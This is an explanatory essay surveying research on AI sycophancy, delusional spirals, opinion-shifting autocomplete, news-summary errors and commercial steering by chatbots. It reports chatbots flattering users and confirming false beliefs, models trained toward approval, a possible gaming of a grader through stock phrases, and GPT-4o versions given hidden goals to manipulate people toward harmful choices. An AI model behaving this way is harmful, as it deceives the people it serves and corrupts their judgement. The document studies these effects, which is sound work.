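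Developers often combine several rewards, so the answer that scores highest overall depends on their weights. Suppose one reward scores an answer's accuracy from 0 to 1 and another scores how much users will like it. An honest answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall if the two rewards have equal weight, but the honest one does if accuracy has twice the weight of approval.

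| Weight on accuracy | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, training favours the flattering answer, although neither answer has changed.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. That was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

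The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' reaction. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, added instructions late on Sunday to restrain the model, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

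In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that had probably helped cause it.

### How sycophantic models are now

A good way to test a model for sycophancy is to ask it the same question from opposite positions and see whether its answer changes. This is better than measuring how often the model agrees with its users, who may often be right. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote 60 opening messages, one for each side of 30 decisions, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported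 the user's side.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined with each generation of its models, though it hasn't disappeared. Very long conversations remain a concern despite these findings, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared only the models' first replies, while many of the worst documented cases developed over dozens of messages.

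### What validation does to people in a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a kind of sycophancy that a fact-checker would miss. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the chatbot is flattering the user while contradicting them.

The team first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models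 also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The experiments tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The replies either endorsed the person's behaviour or disapproved of it. The table shows the difference between these two groups on scales from 1 to 7.

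| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Neither a warm tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated reliably changed how people judged the dispute.

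People also preferred the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

The experiments did not include a neutral-reply or no-reply condition, so the difference may come partly from validation making people surer of themselves and partly from criticism making them less sure. A neutral condition would have been hard to build, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

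Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. Reddit voters had already found the person at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had checked who was to blame in the live chats, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Evidence that people discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger, or what to predict about the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without using a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

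The ordinary chatbot brought users on opposing sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the two sides would move apart, as they should if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

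The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's side. It reduced division between people less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it didn't reliably increase division compared with having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts alongside it. On this account, sycophancy does damage when people get more of it than they are used to or don't expect it at all. The results are consistent with this, since people who used AI less than once a week moved closer together by less than more frequent users did.

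The more sycophantic chatbot was also less popular. This apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings may arise because they compared validation with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreeableness with a higher level of it. People may like some validation but find more of it tiresome. They do notice extreme sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots built to be less so.

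A quarrel also differs from an investment decision because the chatbot hears only one side and the user's opinion of herself is at stake. The 0.22 figure therefore does not prove that sycophancy is harmless in personal matters, though it is good evidence against the idea that any agreeable chatbot makes people more extreme.

### How a chatbot can mislead through its choice of examples

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 participants tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, using only what a chatbot chose to show them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so anyone who sees it learns nothing new but may feel more certain. After each of three sequences, participants stated their guess and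 rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions did about as badly as the chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Another version told to praise participants enthusiastically did slightly better, at 11.8%. The choice of evidence therefore seems to be more of a problem than the compliments.

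The puzzle is artificial, and participants couldn't test their own sequences or look anything up. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, by contrast, the chatbot could contribute facts and arguments that people hadn't considered. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### Sycophancy in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can't show how often chatbots validate false beliefs in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's judgement, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

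- **Beliefs.** The AI leads her to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgements.** She cares about the forest, but the AI presses her into putting economic needs first.
- **Actions.** She asks the AI to write her public comment, and it doesn't express her real position.

The team used Clio, a tool that lets AI models analyse conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. One Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised the behaviour it found, and the tool grouped similar summaries. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues tested the tool on artificial conversations and found that it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the resulting groups contained private information.

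The first two columns of figures below show how often severe potential for each distortion appeared, and how many conversations a day that rate would amount to on a service with 100 million.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Conversations per 100 million | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 | Confirming that strangers are spying on the user |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 | Declaring a partner "toxic" and telling the user to leave |
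| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 | Writing every message the user sends to a partner |

The totals count conversations, not people, and another company's chatbot might have different rates. Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software. When beliefs were at risk, the chatbot had usually validated something the user already suspected, and it rarely invented something outright.

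These figures measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed beforehand or did afterwards. The team also searched the conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs that distortion had occurred. It found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 of all conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some people had sent a message the AI wrote and then came back to say "it wasn't me". Others presumably regretted a message but never told the chatbot, so the team considers these rates a lower bound.

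Classification errors, by contrast, could inflate the severe rates. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a "severe" rating for a "moderate" conversation as agreement. For beliefs, about 4,100 conversations in a million were rated moderate and 770 severe. If the model had wrongly rated just one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. The figure of 77,000 is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

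The study also can't show that Claude caused the distortions. People in a crisis may be more likely both to hold false beliefs and to seek a chatbot's advice. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models had changed, and the people who used them or rated the conversations may have changed too.

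Those ratings show why approval is a poor guide for training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was below average when people appeared to have acted against their own values, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Someone who still believes that his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed.

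Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such answers, then used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies didn't raise the rate of troubling answers much, even though users appear to prefer them, but it didn't lower the rate much either.

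### Delusions and the feedback loop

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes his case and cites almost 300 others collected by the Human Line Project. Press reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

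Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to see whether sycophancy could produce such beliefs in someone who reasons perfectly. Their imaginary user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. She starts at 50% and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it.
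2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot mentions one of them at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent something.
4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

Each fact that points the wrong way multiplies her odds in favour of the false belief by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If she hears 12 more facts for it than against it, her odds are:

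**1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1**

The user is now more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. As a user moves towards the false belief, she voices it more often and so receives more support for it, which strengthens the belief further.

A chatbot that never lies can cause the same thing by selecting its facts. When the user voices the false view, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is:

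**1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64%**

An impartial chatbot would mention a fact that supports the user's mistaken belief only 40% of the time. An agreeable chatbot can make most of what the user hears support that belief just by selecting which facts to mention, even though each statement is true.

The team ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but half of the users spiralled when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk, as did warning users that it might be sycophantic, but neither eliminated it. Warned users spiralled most often when sycophancy was moderate, because they soon recognised a chatbot that agreed with everything. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering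 him but kept talking to it.

Batista and Griffiths proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from each user's guess, individual users grow surer of whatever they guessed first, while the average belief across many users stays the same. A study that measured only averages could miss this, because users who become surer of the truth balance those who become surer of something false.

The models show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or mental illness, but not how often one happens. The imaginary user in these models has no doctor, newspaper or friend to consult. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that real people discount flattery fairly well on average, though there could still be a small number of disastrous cases.

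Clinicians don't yet know whether chatbots cause delusions. Case reports and transcripts can show that someone became deluded during long conversations and that the chatbot encouraged it, but not whether the person would have become deluded anyway. Around a billion people use chatbots, so many of the people who develop delusions each year will be users. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may also withdraw from other people and talk to a chatbot instead. In Torres's case, ketamine is another possible cause because it can distort perception.

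Better evidence would come from following large groups of users over time and comparing how many fall ill after using more and less sycophantic models. Transcripts alone can't provide that evidence, and Sharma and colleagues' "severe" label is a judgement about a conversation, not a diagnosis.

### When people want support

Many people who get an agreeable answer wanted one. Someone who has just lost her job may need comfort more than an assessment of her mistakes, and a novelist may want help developing an idea without an argument about whether it is good. Batista and Griffiths accept that matching the user's ideas is often right in creative work. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else, as patients do to doctors, needn't undermine a person's judgement. On this view, high approval ratings show that people are getting what they want, and a company that overrules them is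 being paternalistic.

This argument is persuasive when people know what they are getting. It is much weaker when someone asks for a second opinion and receives her own opinion back, especially if she takes it for an objective one, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. A chatbot can also comfort people without falsely agreeing with them. It can tell the woman who left the family dinner that the evening sounds painful without confirming that her brother is a narcissist, which it cannot know.

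Deference is also sometimes safer. Sharma and colleagues think that when someone is in immediate danger, a chatbot should put safety and practical help ahead of encouraging her to reflect on her values.

### Reducing sycophancy without needless disagreement

Making a chatbot less agreeable can help people learn. In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones when they solved problems with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one.

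But a developer can easily make a model too disagreeable. If 100 people describe a decision and 70 of them are right, a model that always agrees endorses 30 mistakes, while one that always objects criticises 70 good decisions. In the number puzzle, people who saw sequences chosen to contradict them found the rule about half as often as those who saw random ones. They needed evidence that didn't depend on their guess, and deliberate contradiction depends on it as much as flattery does. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of opposite positions can detect both faults. A good adviser gives the same arguments whichever side the user takes, whereas a flatterer gives the user's side more support and a contrarian gives it less.

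After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users like the model. It also planned to have volunteers try models and give direct feedback before release. These steps address the April 2025 failure if the tests include long conversations as well as single replies.

A developer could also reward answers that people still value weeks later. This should discourage answers that lead someone to send a message they later regret, but not answers that reinforce a false belief the person never gives up. Anthropic suggests safeguards that look for patterns across a user's conversations, since its current ones mostly examine single exchanges. These might detect a suspicion growing into a conspiracy theory, but Anthropic would have to monitor some of its users' most private conversations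 over a longer period.

Sharma and colleagues used a model to grade whether replies supported a user's independence, and found that it sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer that trained a chatbot to score well with this grader could teach it to add such phrases without changing its advice.

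## How AI writing aids and summaries shape opinion without arguing

AI tools that finish people's emails or summarise the news for them favour some words and facts over others. This can change people's opinions even when they weren't asking what to think and nobody set out to persuade them. A writer may accept a suggested sentence and come to believe it, or a summary may leave out the fact that would have changed the reader's mind. Because millions of people use the same few models, they may also end up with similar wording and ideas.

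### Writing something and then believing it

Research on the first of these effects largely began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept each suggestion word by word. Hidden instructions made the model, GPT-3, praise social media for one group of editor users and criticise it for the other.

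Each version of the model made people about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue its side. It also shifted the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards by about 0.2 standard deviations towards that side. Of those who had used the favourable model, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants who rushed were influenced more, but those who spent four to six minutes writing were influenced too. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. Few noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

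To study how AI suggestions shape writers' opinions, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. A writer normally searches her memory for a point, puts it into words and then judges the result. When a suggestion appears two seconds after she stops typing, she starts by judging the suggestion. Suppose she has paused to think about how social media affected her own friendships, and the editor offers a sentence on cyberbullying. If she agrees with it and adds an example, she may never return to thinking about her friendships.

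In the session records, topics the model suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the team accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

### Warnings didn't help

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who wrote with biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the model's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so exposure to the arguments does not seem to explain the whole shift.

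Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so they may have differed from the unaided writers in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none should have been further from the model's position than average. Instead, they were closer to it than the unaided writers were.

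In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the model's suggestions again shifted towards its side, while the unaided writers' opinions did not change. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

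Williams-Ceci offers several possible mechanisms. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggested arguments may also be freshest in their minds when they take the survey. A general warning doesn't obviously interfere with any of these, since writers still have to find the bias themselves. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help. This habit fits the account in *Reactive Writers*, but these experiments didn't test whether it works.

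The experiments used models far more one-sided than an ordinary email tool. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took its assigned side. All the surveys came soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shifts last. The effects of the persuasive conversations described earlier mostly faded over weeks or months. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, describes earlier findings as mixed on whether an assistant's bias passes into people's text. The experiments are good evidence that a company could shift opinion this way if it wanted to, but much weaker evidence that today's writing tools are doing it by accident.

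### What a news summary leaves out

An assistant typically answers a question about the news by finding some articles, picking out a few facts and combining them in its own words. It can get a fact wrong, but even when every fact is right, it can mislead through which facts it picked or how it described them.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest checks on such answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The table lists the main kinds of problem.

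| Problem | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Gemini credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a British newspaper's video |
| Accuracy | 20% | Perplexity described surrogacy as illegal in Czechia, where it is a legal grey area |
| Missing context | 14% | Copilot used an article about a two-sided debate but gave only one side |
| Added opinion | 6% of answers that drew on the broadcasters' material | ChatGPT called Donald Trump's way of setting tariffs "simplistic", a word its source hadn't used |

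Gemini raised the 45% figure considerably. It had significant problems, mostly with sourcing, in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, and they didn't rate human-written summaries for comparison.

Only the last two rows come close to measuring slant. Copilot did worst on context, probably because its answers were the shortest. A short answer can leave out something important without favouring anyone. To measure slant, the journalists would have had to record which side each omission helped.

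In one answer, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source had counted 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The figures 25 and 219 are correct, but omitting the 29 would give a reader nearly the opposite impression. A reader is unlikely to catch this, since some of the journalists needed hours to check a single answer.

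*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) did record which way summaries shifted the tone of their sources, using older and mostly small models. About 7–9% of the models' summaries of news interviews turned neutral material negative, and a similar share turned negative material neutral. Distortions like these might roughly cancel out over many readers, but someone who reads only one summary may still get a distorted account.

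Framing affects what readers think. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing loaded words in liberal news articles with milder ones made no detectable difference to conservative readers, but they trusted the articles more when an AI model reframed the issue itself. An audit that checks only for loaded words could miss the changes that affect readers most.

The answers in the EBU's study date from May and June 2025, and the assistants have changed a lot since then. When the BBC repeated its own earlier test as part of the project, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% within months. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a repeat. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks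 that protect public service media* (2026).

A narrower test from 2026 is more encouraging. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard checked how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which is worrying because people see them without choosing to ask a chatbot.

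### Whether everyone starts to sound the same

In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph, based on the original, the person's bullet points or just a rating of how far they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

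About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing which paragraphs AI had helped with. Ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 attributes. For instance, the standard deviation of how confident the writers seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change came from writers who had seemed unsure of themselves, who gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained less than three.

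The paragraphs written with AI were more alike, but the political opinions in them seemed 4.5 points more extreme, and the writers seemed more hopeful and less angry. Someone who read many of these paragraphs might conclude that the public is surer of its views and more divided than it is.

Warning the writers about these distortions didn't change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Training a second model to pick less distorting drafts reduced the distortion, but the writers liked the results less.

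Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. All three models in the British study pushed nearly every attribute in the same direction. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues and found very similar biases across models on the vast majority of issues. The coding agent in the farming experiment described earlier was similarly consistent from one run to the next.

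People's ideas may not be converging as fast as their prose. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across, not how many different arguments they made, and some of the convergence is weak writing getting better, as happens with a spelling checker. The distortion was only about half as large when the model worked from a person's full paragraph as when it had only a rating, so people who write their own first draft come across more like themselves in the final one.

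Sycophancy has the opposite effect, since Batista and Griffiths' proof in the previous section implies that a chatbot that tells each user what she already believes will keep people's opinions different. Convergence can also be good. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's opinions converged and became more accurate. To tell whether a loss of variety is harmful, researchers have to check whether people are converging on something true.

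### The lock-in hypothesis

If people's writing increasingly contains ideas from AI models, and developers train new models on that writing, a mistake could go round in a circle. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that a whole population could become stuck with confident false beliefs in this way. The proposed loop has four steps:

1. A model learns the views that are common in its training text.
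2. People who use the model adopt some of those views.
3. They write them down, in chats or on the web.
4. A later model learns from this text as though it were fresh evidence.

A simple calculation, which isn't taken from the study, shows why this could be a problem. Suppose people estimate a risk on a scale from 0 to 100. Their estimates average 60, with a standard deviation of 20, and the right answer is 40. Each new model repeats the average, and everyone then moves a fifth of the way towards it. After five models, the standard deviation is:

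**20 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 6.6**

The average is still 60. Nobody has learned anything, but the disagreement that might have made people reconsider has mostly gone. If people also treat the agreement around them as independent confirmation, they will become surer of the wrong answer. The calculation leaves out what people learn elsewhere. A good investigation or experiment could still move the average towards 40.

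In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, the feedback loop itself and people's excessive trust in the AI. In their simulations, the variety of ideas starts to fall well before beliefs become stuck, so a drop could serve as an early warning. They looked for such a drop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that users' ideas became less varied around the release of new versions. They describe this as partial support.

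That seems fair. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and it may attract different users or tasks. Even if the new version did cause the drop, this would be evidence that models influence people, not that models had learned from people's AI-shaped text and reproduced it.

| Part of the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People adopt ideas from a model | Observed in co-writing experiments |
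| Users' conversations become less varied | Observed in WildChat, but the cause is uncertain |
| Later models pass the same ideas back and strengthen them | Modelled |
| A population settles on a confident false belief | Modelled |

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* adds some laboratory evidence about excessive trust. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and using it made their own judgements more biased. But judging faces for a few seconds is very different from forming political beliefs over several years.

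### How this differs from newspapers and television

Slanted selection of facts and shared ideas are much older than AI. Editors have always chosen which facts to print, and for decades much of a country might watch the same evening news.

A newspaper gives readers arguments to accept or reject, but a writing aid is interactive and supplies arguments while people are still working out what they think, in sentences that will carry their names. The experiment on standardised tests suggests that this matters, because the same arguments had less effect when participants read them as a list.

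The difference in scale is less clear. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to help them write, and Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But those people would all have to move in the same direction and still hold the new opinion when they voted. No co-writing experiment has tested whether that happens. Relatively few people get their news from chatbots. Advanced Television cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents did so in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier.

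The AI suggestions other people receive are also harder to inspect than a newspaper, which anyone can buy and criticise, and whose slant most regular readers roughly know. A suggestion in someone's draft disappears once she types past it. Jakesch and colleagues note that the opinions in a model's output may be accidental and may vary with the user and the product, so even its developer may not know about them.

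The EBU audit contains a possible example. When journalists asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, one assistant, asked to use Canadian sources, named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while a different assistant, asked to use Belgian sources, named the European Union. The difference may come from the assistant as well as the choice of sources. Each answer would seem reasonable to the person who asked, who would have no reason to compare it with the other.

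## How AI advice can steer spending and prices

A shopper might ask a chatbot to recommend a washing machine for under $600. She wants the machine that suits her best, but the company running the chatbot may earn more if she buys a different one. Brands may pay the company to show their products, and shops may pay it a commission on each sale. If the company makes money from time spent in its app, it also has a reason to keep her browsing.

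Salespeople have the same conflict of interest, but shoppers expect it of them. A chatbot that also helps with homework and tax forms can seem like a neutral adviser. Its operator could have it rank a paying brand first, leave out a cheaper machine, or praise the sponsored one in detail and mention only complaints about its rivals, all without disclosing the payment. If the shopper lets an AI agent place the order, she may never see the alternatives.

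### What a hidden goal does to people's choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested how far a chatbot with a hidden goal can lead people away from a good choice. Some of the 233 participants imagined they were shopping and chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

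Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were a probable scam, a product over the buyer's budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help. The other two had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics to use, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

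| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The study's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table's top row, but the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report is consistent with the table.

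Giving the model the list of tactics did not reliably change how often people switched to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden goal is enough to do harm is slightly too strong, because the model without the list was still awarded points for steering people towards harmful options and instructed to consider their vulnerabilities. An ordinary advertiser's instructions would probably be milder. Participants also chose among unbranded products for an imaginary person, with none of their own money at stake.

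Most people didn't seem to notice the AI's hidden goal. Of those who discussed purchases with the hidden-goal version, 86.8% found it helpful and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them directly about motives.

### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment that was closer to real shopping. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, believed they would receive the book they picked from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

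The last column below scores how well people could identify the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
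| Chatbot argued for them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatbots swayed people when instructed to persuade them, but switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The five models didn't differ reliably in how persuasive they were when given that instruction.

The models rarely invented anything. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they attached warnings and caveats to the others. Much of the steering came from how they described the unsponsored books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats or with flatter descriptions of the unsponsored books. The models almost always used superlatives for the sponsored books, but these had no clear link to people's choices.

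The experiment gives stronger evidence that the chatbot influenced people's choices than that it left them worse off. The team picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so. After the team revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Real advertisers, however, have more reason to promote products with high profit margins, which may be worse value for buyers.

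### Whether disclosure helps

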